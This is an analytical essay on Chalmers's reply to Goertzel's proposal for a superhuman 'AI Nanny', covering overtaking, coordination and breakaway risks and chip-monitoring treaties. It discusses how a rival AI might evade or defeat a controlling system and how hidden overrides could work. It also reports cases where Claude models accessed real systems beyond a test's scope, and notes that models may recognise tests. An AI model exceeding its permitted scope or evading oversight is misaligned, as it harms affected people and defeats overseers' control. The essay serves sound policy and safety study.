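# Chalmers's Reply to Goertzel's Proposal for a Global AI Nanny

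## What is an AI Nanny, and why did Goertzel propose one?

An AI Nanny is a proposed artificial intelligence, somewhat more intelligent than any human, that would watch over the whole world and stop people from building anything more intelligent until they understood how to do it well. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed it in 2011 and 2012. It would hold off dangerous technologies and look after people's material needs for up to two centuries, then hand over control. Goertzel did not much like the idea, but he thought the other ways of dealing with fast-moving technology were less workable.

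The proposal belongs to a debate about the singularity, or intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself, and that one could do the same. Academic philosophers wrote little about the subject until 2010, when David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, analysed it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

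Uziel Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium that followed, recalls that he and Chalmers settled on a special issue at a party at the end of a consciousness conference in Tucson. The commentaries filled two issues. Goertzel's contribution, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), appeared in volume 19, numbers 1–2, on pages 96 to 111. Chalmers answered all 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), published in numbers 7–8 of the same volume. In his one paragraph on Goertzel, he wrote that the idea deserved serious consideration, but he worried that someone would build a more intelligent AI before the nanny was ready.

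### What could stop a singularity

Goertzel started from a remark about what might prevent an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that.

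Each step includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because counting anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater would have made his conclusion almost true by definition.

Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational and depend on what people or machines want. Humans might no longer want to build AI+, or governments might block the work by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because humans designed it not to, or because it saw that a successor was not in its interests.

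Chalmers wrote that the most likely defeaters are motivational, but he gave surprisingly little argument for this. He did explain why he found several other obstacles unconvincing. For instance, he thought that human intelligence is probably nowhere near the physical limit and that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last through many generations of AI+. But he said only that he could not exclude disasters, which is no reason to rank them below motivational defeaters. He also did not think we could count on a defeater of any kind, since active prevention might not work indefinitely.

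One passage in Chalmers's article comes close to the idea of an AI Nanny. A believer in the singularity might say that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater successors would be enough to start one. Chalmers agreed that this may well be true if that system came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might control it and block the path to AI++. Goertzel's proposal can be read as a plan to make sure that the controlling system is built first.

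Goertzel introduced the nanny as one plausible way a motivational defeater might arise. He described such defeaters as cases where humanity, or human-level AI, abandons the effort to go further. The nanny fits better under active prevention, since many people might still want to build a superintelligence but be unable to. A nanny that eventually steps aside is also an odd defeater. It would be an AI+ that held back AI++ for up to 200 years, where Chalmers allowed only decades, but AI++ could still arrive after that.

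### What the nanny would be and do

Goertzel (2011) had already described the machine in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, an essay from *H+ Magazine* that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies carried in September 2011. The details of the design, the argument for it and the replies to critics come from that essay.

The nanny would be about as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes, which makes it an AI+ but well short of an AI++. It could watch people through surveillance systems across the world, online and off. It could also physically intervene, using an enormous number of robots under its control and its links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in homes and buildings.

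It would hold an explicit set of goals and choose whichever actions it calculated would best serve them. Goertzel suggested seven:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence quickly;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers;
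- a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against doing what a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
- a mandate to keep an open mind when thoughtful humans suggest that it has misread its goals.

The ban on threatening technologies would require the nanny to delay the singularity, though this list doesn't include that as a separate instruction. A more intelligent AI under someone else's control would be among the most threatening technologies possible. The nanny also could not turn itself into such an AI, at least not quickly. Yet it must eventually hand over control to one, so it has to let somebody develop one under its supervision. Goertzel left open how the nanny would distinguish permitted research from forbidden research.

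Goertzel also called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary. Critics asked what would happen if people learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years. Goertzel accepted that they would have to wait another 180, but replied that they would be living well and not dying, so a little patience would do no harm. However, the mandate's wording sets a deadline rather than a fixed term, so it seems to allow an earlier handover. If the 200 years ended without a solution, he suggested launching the nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control.

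Goertzel offered this description as a sketch of a general class of systems, and expected any real nanny to differ from it. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. An AI Nanny would give humanity more time, while technology kept advancing in the milder form that the futurist Max More calls a "Surge".

### The argument from five premises

Goertzel rested the case for building a nanny on these claims:

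1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for someone who wants to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will be less and less able to monitor technology around the world and head off disasters.
4. A nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI, or any other technology, with a predictably high chance of launching a good singularity.
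5. A permanent or very long-term limit on new technology is undesirable.

He called the fifth normative, a judgement about what is good. The other four are empirical, and he thought each likely but not certain.

The argument is roughly that technology will keep advancing and will put more destructive power in more hands. Goertzel asked his readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training joining terrorists, and to compare what they could do at the time with what they could do a couple of decades later. Human agencies will not be able to monitor all of this, so something with more than human ability has to. A superintelligence that reliably shared our values could do it, but would probably come later than a nanny because it is harder to build. Since a permanent clampdown would be bad, the nanny should eventually stand down. Trying to build one is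 therefore "probably a good idea".

The word "probably" matters because the premises do not strictly imply Goertzel's conclusion. Someone could accept all five and still think a nanny impossible to build, or too dangerous to switch on. Goertzel treated feasibility as a separate question and guessed that building one would take a couple of decades of concerted effort. On danger, he required only that the nanny be better than the alternatives, which is a weaker requirement than being safe.

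The objection to permanent limits is also hard to reconcile with the journal version of the proposal, whose abstract allows for a nanny designed to forestall the singularity "eternally" as well as one that only delays it. Anyone who wanted the eternal kind would have to give up the fifth premise and find another reason to build it.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, disputed the claim that a nanny is much easier to build than a Friendly AI, meaning an AI that reliably stays benevolent towards humans. According to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong wiki entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, the pair suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had encountered a stronger objection, that a nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, and found it wholly implausible. He thought the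 hard part of Friendly AI was keeping a system's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, and the nanny would hardly rewrite itself.

That saves some work, but the designers still have to get the goals right. An AI that must avoid whatever a strong majority of humans would oppose, if they knew about it, needs some account of what counts as knowing and of how to work out what billions of people would think. So the nanny may well be easier to build, but by a smaller margin than Goertzel supposed. In his premise, he also compares it only with an AI fit to launch a good singularity, whereas Chalmers would compare it with an ordinary AI of the same intelligence and no special duties.

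### The alternatives Goertzel rejected

Goertzel's case depends on the nanny being better than the other options, so he considered several of them. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up the dangerous parts of a technology and keeping the rest. Kurzweil admitted that it was hard to decide how finely to draw the lines, but he thought it could be done. Goertzel doubted that anyone could enforce them, because regulators are slow and more people need watching as destructive technology gets cheaper. He thought fine-grained relinquishment would need some form of nanny anyway.

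The computer scientist Bill Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted to relinquish much more. Goertzel objected that they had no practical way to bring this about. If the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he wrote, China and Russia would most likely see an economic and political opportunity and carry on. This is a fair point against Joy and McKibben, but any attempt to build a nanny would face the same kind of rivalry.

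Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed building Friendly AI first and letting it guide humanity through the singularity. Goertzel called such a system the best of both worlds but said that nobody had any idea how to make one. It seemed to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI, molecular assemblers and synthetic organisms might arrive through a series of moderate breakthroughs mixed with normal engineering. Much of the case for a stopgap depends on this difference, because there would be little reason to spend effort on a nanny if Friendly AI were likely to come as early as the dangers.

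Goertzel also considered the view of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who expected machines to make humanity obsolete and asked why we should regret that if they turned out to be better than us. Goertzel discussed this view respectfully in one paragraph but did not really rebut it. He did point out that humanity could vanish without any worthy successor taking its place, which ought to trouble even someone who shares de Garis's outlook.

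### How much he conceded to his critics

Goertzel had discussed the idea with people for about a year, and he reported that he found none of their objections compelling. He was much less confident in his replies. He conceded at least part of nearly every objection, apart from those about technical difficulty, smarter rivals and world government.

Goertzel was firmest on whether the nanny would keep its goals. When critics feared that it might decide to become a dictator, he told them not to anthropomorphize. He argued that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. Some critics cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that Omohundro's reasoning was mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing with rough equals,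 and that the nanny would have none unless somebody got past its defences. He may be right, but the design builds in something very like one of those drives, since a mandate to prevent technologies that threaten its work is close to an instruction to protect the nanny's own position.

An AI Nanny could keep its goals faithfully and still misinterpret them. Goertzel conceded that this was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His safeguard was to require the nanny to be open-minded about the possibility that it had misinterpreted its goals, but he recognized that it might misinterpret this requirement too, and then closed-mindedly get everything else wrong. He advised getting a sense of how the system behaved before giving it too much power, then fell back on comparing the nanny with the alternatives.

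Another critic imagined someone spotting a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny starts up, when it is too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel replied only "Oops." He could have added that people would be able to plead with the nanny because of its mandate to be open-minded and its inhibition against acting in ways a strong majority would oppose. But neither would help if the flaw lay in how the nanny understood those two goals.

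Goertzel acknowledged that it was "possible" for the builders to hide an override in the system so that it obeyed only them, but he offered two reasons for hope. The builders would know that anyone who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password, and an open, international and democratic project would make an override harder to hide. The second reason is much stronger, because fear of torture might deter the builders during construction, but once the nanny was running, whoever held the override would command the most powerful security force on Earth.

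Goertzel agreed with the complaint that the whole thing is odious, but said that government is odious too, and we put up with it because its absence would be worse. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and said that the idea of a nanny irritated him. This concession weakens his argument less than his others do, because he had claimed only that he knew of nothing less odious that was still moderately realistic. He ended by asking for alternatives, and called the essay a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms.

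### What he has said since

Goertzel (2015) returned to the proposal in one paragraph of *Superintelligence*, a long review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. The nanny was still a temporary system for protecting humanity from its own technology, but now it might also manage the passage "to and through a Singularity". In the 2011 version, it was to hold off the singularity and then give way to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel admitted that the nanny would be a kind of police state, but hoped that compassionate ethics and material abundance would make it very different from those in history. Just before this, he had dismissed using a global police state to stop all technology as very difficult, ethically questionable and unlikely to work. The nanny would restrict technology more selectively, but it would need much of the same machinery.

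He called the argument "certainly not bulletproof", though he thought it had fewer holes than Bostrom's. He also suggested that something like a nanny might emerge partly by itself, without anyone deliberately building it, as various groups pursued their own aims using AI-powered sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch each other and the authorities. Elsewhere in the same review he argued for open-source development, which he expected to produce many AIs in different places that would have to coordinate with one another. He guessed that this would prevent disasters better than a single project would. That seems hard to reconcile with one nanny controlling the world's robots.

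More recently, Goertzel has been sceptical of calls for delay. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the leading laboratories to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) agreed that the risks were real and that the field was proceeding without enough care, but he thought the worry was mixed with self-interest and elitism. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he argued for accelerating AI and gave 2029 as his date for human-level systems. A person can distrust a slowdown run by competing companies and still favour one enforced by a machine, but arguing for acceleration is very different from wanting two centuries to think things over, as Goertzel did in 2011.

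## Would a rival AI overtake the nanny before it was built?

Chalmers raised a worry that he said Goertzel had not considered. Even if an AI Nanny is feasible, he wrote, it is "certainly much more difficult" to build than a regular AI, meaning a system of the same intelligence without the nanny's special goals and limits. He concluded that by the time anyone has built a nanny at intelligence level n, we can expect a regular AI at level n + 1, and the nanny will be obsolete. He made this objection in two sentences, without giving an example or defending the word "certainly", so anyone who wants to test the argument has to reconstruct much of it.

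In steps, it looks roughly like this:

1. An AI Nanny at level n is much harder to build than a regular AI at level n.
2. Regular AI keeps advancing while the nanny's builders are at work.
3. So a regular AI at level n + 1 will exist when the nanny is ready.
4. So the nanny will be obsolete when it is ready.

Chalmers assumed without stating it that regular AI keeps advancing, which few people would dispute. But his conclusions also depend on three other assumptions. First, the nanny project and its rivals must have comparable resources, since a much richer project could take on a harder job and still finish early. Chalmers allowed for this when he mentioned a worldwide project. Second, the extra time needed to build a nanny must be at least as long as regular AI takes to advance from level n to level n + 1. Third, a rival's one-level lead must outweigh everything else the nanny would have,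 including its surveillance systems and robots.

Whether one level would be enough depends on how big a level is, which Chalmers did not say. Elsewhere in the reply he pointed out that each generation of AI in his argument exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount, δ. But δ could be tiny. If a level is a small step, regular AI will probably reach level n + 1 before the nanny is finished, but being slightly cleverer than a machine that controls the world's robots may not help it much. If a level is more like the step from apes to humans, the advantage would probably be decisive, but regular AI might take a long time to reach level n + 1.

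The objection is therefore strongest if regular AI advances quickly and in large steps. Chalmers had some reason to expect this, since he argued in 2010 that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next generation improve by significantly more than 10%.

It is also unclear what Chalmers meant by "obsolete". He may have meant that a more intelligent rival could evade or defeat the nanny. Or he may have meant that the nanny would have lost its purpose, because he described its job as preventing further attempts to build AI+ and somebody would already have succeeded. But Goertzel wanted to delay the singularity, and a single AI+ outside the nanny's control is not yet a singularity. A nanny that could contain that AI+ would still serve Goertzel's purpose, so the argument seems to need the claim that the rival could evade or defeat it.

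### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that at ordinary effort regular AI reaches level n after 10 years and level n + 1 after 12, while a nanny at level n takes 15. The nanny takes five years longer than regular AI at the same level, but regular AI needs only two years to climb a level, so a rival at level n + 1 would arrive three years before the nanny.

The nanny project has to do 15 years of work in less than 12 to finish before the level n + 1 system appears, so it must work more than 1.25 times as fast as it would at ordinary effort. Even then, regular AIs as intelligent as the nanny could have been running for up to two years. To have the nanny running before any regular AI is as intelligent, the builders must finish in less than 10 years, working more than 1.5 times as fast as they would at ordinary effort.

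More generally, let T be the time regular AI takes to reach level n, g the further time it takes to reach level n + 1, and d the extra time needed for a nanny. The nanny project beats the level n + 1 system only if it exceeds ordinary speed by a factor of more than

(T + d) / (T + g).

If d is smaller than g, this is less than 1 and the nanny is built first even at ordinary effort. For instance, if regular AI took six years to climb from level n to level n + 1, it would reach level n + 1 after 16 years, a year after the nanny was built. The nanny would be just as hard to build as before, so its difficulty alone cannot establish Chalmers's conclusion.

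Faster progress by rivals strengthens the objection if the nanny's builders get no benefit from whatever is speeding it up. If the level n + 1 system then arrives after 10.5 years instead of 12, the nanny project has to work more than about 1.43 times as fast. If AI tools instead halved the time needed for every part of the work, the dates would be 5, 6 and 7.5 years, and the required factor would still be 1.25. So it matters whether AI can help with choosing and checking a system's goals as much as it helps with making systems more intelligent. It may not, because a test can show fairly directly that a new system is better at mathematics or programming, but a system that behaves well on a test might still have the wrong goals.

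AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR, a group of outside evaluators, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development. This makes short gaps between levels of AI easier to believe in, though we can't infer from it how long the next level will take.

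### How much harder is a nanny to build?

Goertzel distinguished two reasons critics gave for thinking a nanny too hard to build. Some doubted that anyone could build an AI slightly more intelligent than humans, and others doubted that anyone could turn such an AI into a nanny. He answered the first group with a survey from a 2009 conference, in which many AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. The survey does not answer Chalmers's objection, because whatever makes AI easier for the nanny's builders also makes it easier for their rivals. Only the work of turning the AI into a nanny, which Goertzel called "nannifying", can make the nanny arrive later than a rival AI.

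Goertzel thought the difficulty of nannifying an AI would depend on its design. It would probably not be much of an issue for systems such as OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA, which draw on cognitive science and represent their goals explicitly. It might be more serious for an AI that closely copied the human brain, if its designers did not understand well how it worked. He expected systems with explicit goals to come first, and his own research took that approach.

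The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks shaped by training rather than built on an explicit design, and their developers cannot inspect them to find a list of goals. In this respect they are closer to the case that worried Goertzel than to the one he was counting on. Someone could still build a nanny on an explicit design, but they would be competing with a kind of AI that has so far been more successful.

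Muehlhauser and Salamon's criticism that a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI also supports Chalmers's reply. The builders of a regular AI could switch it on without solving those problems. So if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the nanny's extra building time could be very long, because Goertzel himself thought that Friendly AI would need astounding breakthroughs. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) similarly thought that a nanny as intelligent as Goertzel's would be exactly as hard to control as any other strong AI.

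Recent attempts to check the goals of existing models give some idea of the work involved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies, that the company had failed to notice. It gave four arguments, and claimed that each made such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". The limitations it listed included the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. Such sudden changes would be especially difficult for the builders of a nanny, because it has to be more intelligent than anything they have already tested.

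Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it does not settle the question. But their main reason for reassurance could not apply to a nanny, because a machine with the power to police the world would have to be very capable.

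Even finding out what a model has done can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth only after noticing, while gathering transcripts for METR, that the first search had missed some. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, drawn from a wider range, and found nothing else as serious.

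The UK AI Security Institute gave another Claude model a security challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If each run carried the same risk, a tester who tried only five would have had about a three in ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. These tests ran without the usual safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often released models misbehave, but they suggest that a nanny's builders would need to test it a great deal before trusting it with the world's robots.

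Developers of regular AI face the same uncertainty, but they can release a model without resolving it if they think the model is too limited to do catastrophic harm. The nanny's builders would need much stronger evidence, and this is probably the best support for Chalmers's claim about difficulty. The nanny's other requirements are weaker support, because much of that work could go on alongside the AI research. Goertzel pointed out that surveillance technology was advancing quickly for unrelated reasons, and robots have many commercial uses. Chalmers is probably right that a nanny is much harder to build than a regular AI, but nobody can yet say whether it would take two years longer or 50.

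### Could the nanny stop a more intelligent rival?

Some of Goertzel's critics asked how the nanny would recognise a technology more intelligent than itself and stop it in time. He told them to imagine a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This is a reasonable answer if the nanny is already in charge, because it only has to stop less intelligent people before they finish their work. Chalmers was worried about the years before the nanny takes charge. If another project has already produced a level n + 1 system by then, the nanny will not be the most intelligent system when it starts.

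Being overtaken would also undermine Goertzel's answer to Omohundro, which depended on the nanny having no rough equals. The nanny would have at least one competitor, and probably several, since regular AIs at its own level would have appeared even before the one that overtook it. So even if the nanny survived, it might behave worse than Goertzel expected.

Chalmers remarked in 2010 that earlier AI+ systems might control a later one. He was not discussing nannies, but his remark implies that greater intelligence does not guarantee control, so a nanny built even shortly before its rivals might control them. If the overtaking objection is right that regular AIs would come first, however, they might control the nanny instead. Chalmers added that such questions depend on the motives and capacities of future systems, which are hard to predict.

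The nanny's surveillance and robots might make up for being one level behind. A level n + 1 system confined to one company's data centre would be vulnerable if the nanny could cut the power and send in machines to guard the building. But the nanny would need to have that control already, and people would have to give it that control or let the nanny take it. Turchin and colleagues complained that Goertzel's proposal does not explain how the first AI would gain its global power. In the overtaking scenario, the nanny would have to gain that power while a more intelligent system and its owner had strong reason to object.

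The nanny would also find it hard to catch up, because it has a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence quickly. Goertzel acknowledged that this would stop it from making itself dramatically more intelligent, but thought that acceptable for 200 years. This makes sense if the nanny has no rivals, but a rival without the inhibition could go on to level n + 2 while the nanny stayed roughly where it was. The builders could remove the inhibition, but they would then have to keep the nanny's goals stable while it redesigned itself, which Goertzel considered the hard part of Friendly AI. Turchin and colleagues, drawing on the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala, argued that an AI could gain a decisive advantage without improving itself if it was good enough at designing weapons or planning strategy. That possibility helps the nanny somewhat, but a regular AI at level n + 1 would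 presumably be better at both.

### Are there quicker ways to build one?

The objection is easiest to picture if the nanny's builders start level with everyone else. But whoever is leading the race could build a regular AI first and then turn it into a nanny, which is close to how Goertzel divided up the work. The leader would have to stop advancing its regular AI during the conversion, and the runner-up might overtake it. That risk would depend less on the total difficulty of building a nanny than on how long the conversion took and how far ahead the leader was.

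In the illustrative example, the leader has a level n system after 10 years and needs another five to convert it into the nanny. If its nearest rival is always one year behind, the rival reaches level n + 1 after 13 years, two years before the nanny is ready. With a lead of more than three years, the leader would finish the nanny before the rival reached level n + 1. With a lead of more than five, it would finish before the rival reached even level n. The leader might shorten the conversion by using its level n system to help, but it would then be relying on an AI whose goals it had not finished checking.

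Turchin and colleagues called the extra time a leader can spend on safety a "safety time gap", and imagined a leader that was years ahead. They also worried that the chance for a large international nanny project might already be disappearing, since many large companies had their own AI projects and could draw on plentiful hardware and published research. The same conditions would make a long lead hard to keep. Converting the leader's system into a nanny is still the best reply to Chalmers that keeps Goertzel's design intact, because it could work even if a nanny is much harder to build than a regular AI.

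Another possibility is to build something less ambitious. Turchin and colleagues describe four kinds of nanny, and Goertzel's is the most intelligent. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. Another is a net of narrow AIs, each good at a limited task, that could act as a police force. The last is a large neural network that relies more on stored knowledge than on quick thinking, or perhaps a copy of a human mind running at high speed, which they call an "AI king".

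A narrow nanny could largely avoid the overtaking objection. Regular AI could move one level ahead of a simple surveillance system without much consequence, because it might still be far less capable than a human. The surveillance system would only have to be working before anyone built an AI that could evade it. In the example, a narrow nanny that took eight years to build would be ready two years before the first level n system.

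The drawback is that such a supervisor would no longer be more intelligent than humans. Goertzel wanted a superhuman nanny because he expected humans to become less and less able to monitor technology. A simple system would have to compensate for its weaker understanding by monitoring more widely. It might recognise a large data centre but miss a clever new method that needed much less computing power. Turchin and colleagues hoped for a nanny intelligent enough to control research but weak enough for people to control. One of their suggestions was to build it from many opaque neural networks. This would make it harder for the system to improve itself, but also harder for the builders to check its goals.

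## Could coordination keep the nanny project ahead?

Chalmers suggested that "an enormous amount of co-ordination" might avoid the overtaking problem. He tentatively gave the example of a worldwide Manhattan Project for the nanny, with far more resources than any other project. But he thought it "far from clear" that such coordination was feasible, and the risks seemed enormous to him. If a single rogue project broke away before the nanny was complete, the result could be worse than what might have happened without the nanny.

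Pooling resources would speed up the nanny and slow down its rivals, since chips and researchers that join one project have to leave another. Suppose again that regular AI would reach level n + 1 after 12 years and that the nanny takes 15. If the rivals lost enough resources to halve their speed, they would need 24 years, and the nanny would be ready nine years before them even if its builders worked no faster than usual. However, a coalition that could hold back every rival for 15 years would already be doing much of the nanny's job, so it might not need a nanny.

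### Why might a breakaway be worse than no attempt?

Chalmers did not explain this, and reckless projects could also appear in a world without a nanny project. So the breakaway objection holds only if trying to build a nanny itself makes a reckless project more likely or more harmful. I. J. Good's argument and Goertzel's design suggest a few ways this could happen, though Chalmers mentions none of them in his reply.

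The developers who join a nanny project will probably be the ones who worry most about safety. While they spend years getting the nanny's goals right, the least careful developer keeps building its own AI and finishes first. Without the project, one of the careful developers might have finished first.

The word "breakaway" also suggests a member of the project who leaves and takes the shared research. Goertzel's builders need an AI+ before they can turn it into a nanny. Anyone who copied the system before that change would have an AI+ without the nanny's goals, and it might well be the most advanced in the world. Nothing might keep it in check, since a world that had put its effort into one unfinished nanny would have few other AI+ systems. A group that expected the nanny to shut it out for 200 years would also have a strong reason to hurry.

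### When would the attempt be worth making?

A small calculation shows what the objection needs. Let a finished nanny be worth 80, no attempt 50 and a breakaway 20. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance of a breakaway, and the nanny succeeds whenever there isn't one, the attempt is worth

80(1 − p) + 20p = 80 − 60p.

This is more than 50 only if p is below one half.

Small risks of defection can add up to a probability of about one half, because it takes just one breakaway. If ten groups in the project each had an independent 7% chance of defecting before the nanny was complete, the chance of at least one defection would be about 52%. Risk also builds up over time. A steady risk of 3.5% a year comes to about 51% over the couple of decades that Goertzel allowed for. Extra resources would therefore help even if no rival were close behind, because a quicker project gives people less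 time to break away.

The project might also collapse harmlessly. If a harmless collapse is worth 50, the same as no attempt, then the attempt is worthwhile whenever success is more likely than a breakaway, no matter how unlikely both are.

Neither Goertzel nor Chalmers gave any numbers, but they would probably disagree most about the 50 for making no attempt. Goertzel would probably put it lower, given how dangerous he expected technology to become. If he put it at 30, the attempt would be worth making as long as the chance of a breakaway was below five in six. At 20, a breakaway would be no worse than making no attempt, so the objection would disappear. Chalmers might instead think that 20 is too high for a breakaway. If a breakaway led to human extinction and we counted that as 0, while keeping no attempt at 50, the chance of a breakaway would have to be below three in eight. Someone who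 disliked living under a nanny, or expected it to misread its goals, would also want to lower the 80.

### Would danger bring governments together?

Critics told Goertzel that setting up a nanny would require a world government. He conceded that it would, "sort of." Either one party would build and install the nanny without asking everyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He found both conceivable. He thought the world was moving towards greater unity "in fits and starts", and that cooperation would probably become a lot easier once leaders saw how profound the risks were.

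Goertzel also mentioned the Manhattan Project to show how much people can do when they try. But he said that "we wanted to win a war", and a worldwide project would have no enemy to beat. It would need the same effort from governments that had spent years competing with each other.

He recommended an open, international process to guard against a hidden override. That process might also persuade governments to join, since they could check what they were joining. However, a rogue project could use whatever the nanny project published. Keeping the research secret would make that harder, but it would also give the partners more reason to suspect each other.

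In 2010, two years before his reply, Chalmers reported a conversation that makes cooperation look difficult. He was discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, when somebody asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. Chalmers wrote in a footnote that the consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. He added that there might even be an arms race once people recognized the potential consequences. On this reasoning, an American AI+ would be risky for the US government, but a Chinese one would be far worse.

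Goertzel expected that seeing the danger would bring governments together, while Chalmers thought it might lead them to race each other. An informal conversation at a military academy is weak evidence of what a government would do, but the reasoning is hard to fault for a country acting alone. It applies less to a joint agreement under which the foreign power stops too. Such an agreement would depend heavily on whether each side could tell that the other had stopped.

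### Could people catch a rogue project without a nanny?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, drafted a treaty that would in effect be a motivational defeater, with people doing this work instead of a nanny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, which in Chalmers's terms would be at least an AI+.

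The treaty relies on the need for thousands of expensive, specialised chips to build advanced AI. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. The H100 is a powerful AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would monitor and require approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. To find hidden chips, it would use supply records, intelligence agencies, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. If it found a rogue project, it would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work.

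Counting chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the coalition's monitoring threshold. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could realistically interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

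Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why inspectors should track chips rather than search for secret data centres. A government could spread 100,000 chips over 20 sites, each using about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and too little to reveal the site. Chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips. Most of the more technical verification methods need years of development, although physical inspections could often replace them.

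These proposals challenge Goertzel's premise that humans will be less and less able to monitor technology. He seems to have been too pessimistic about AI, at least while it depends on chips that few factories can make. He may still be right in the longer run. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to try now to design methods that could withstand superintelligent AI, which might find a new way of making chips or break the encryption that inspectors rely on. The treaty also covers only AI, while Goertzel also worried about synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

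Human monitoring could therefore hold back rivals while somebody builds a nanny, which would take over before the monitoring stops working. The draft treaty leaves some room for this, since it lists a cautious AI project under global monitoring among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions. Until then, a ban has one advantage over a nanny project, which is that defectors have no half-built AI+ to steal. But a ban can also hold back those who comply while others catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years.

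One future imagined in Scher and Thiergart's study includes something very like a nanny. In the 2030s, an American company uses AI to solve the main technical problems of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A superhuman AI then sets up worldwide monitoring to stop anyone from building a misaligned AI. Goertzel wanted a nanny to buy time for solving such problems, so this one comes too late for that, though it could still police reckless developers. Even this AI needs a lot of trust and political support before it can start work.

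### Could the threat of sabotage do the job?

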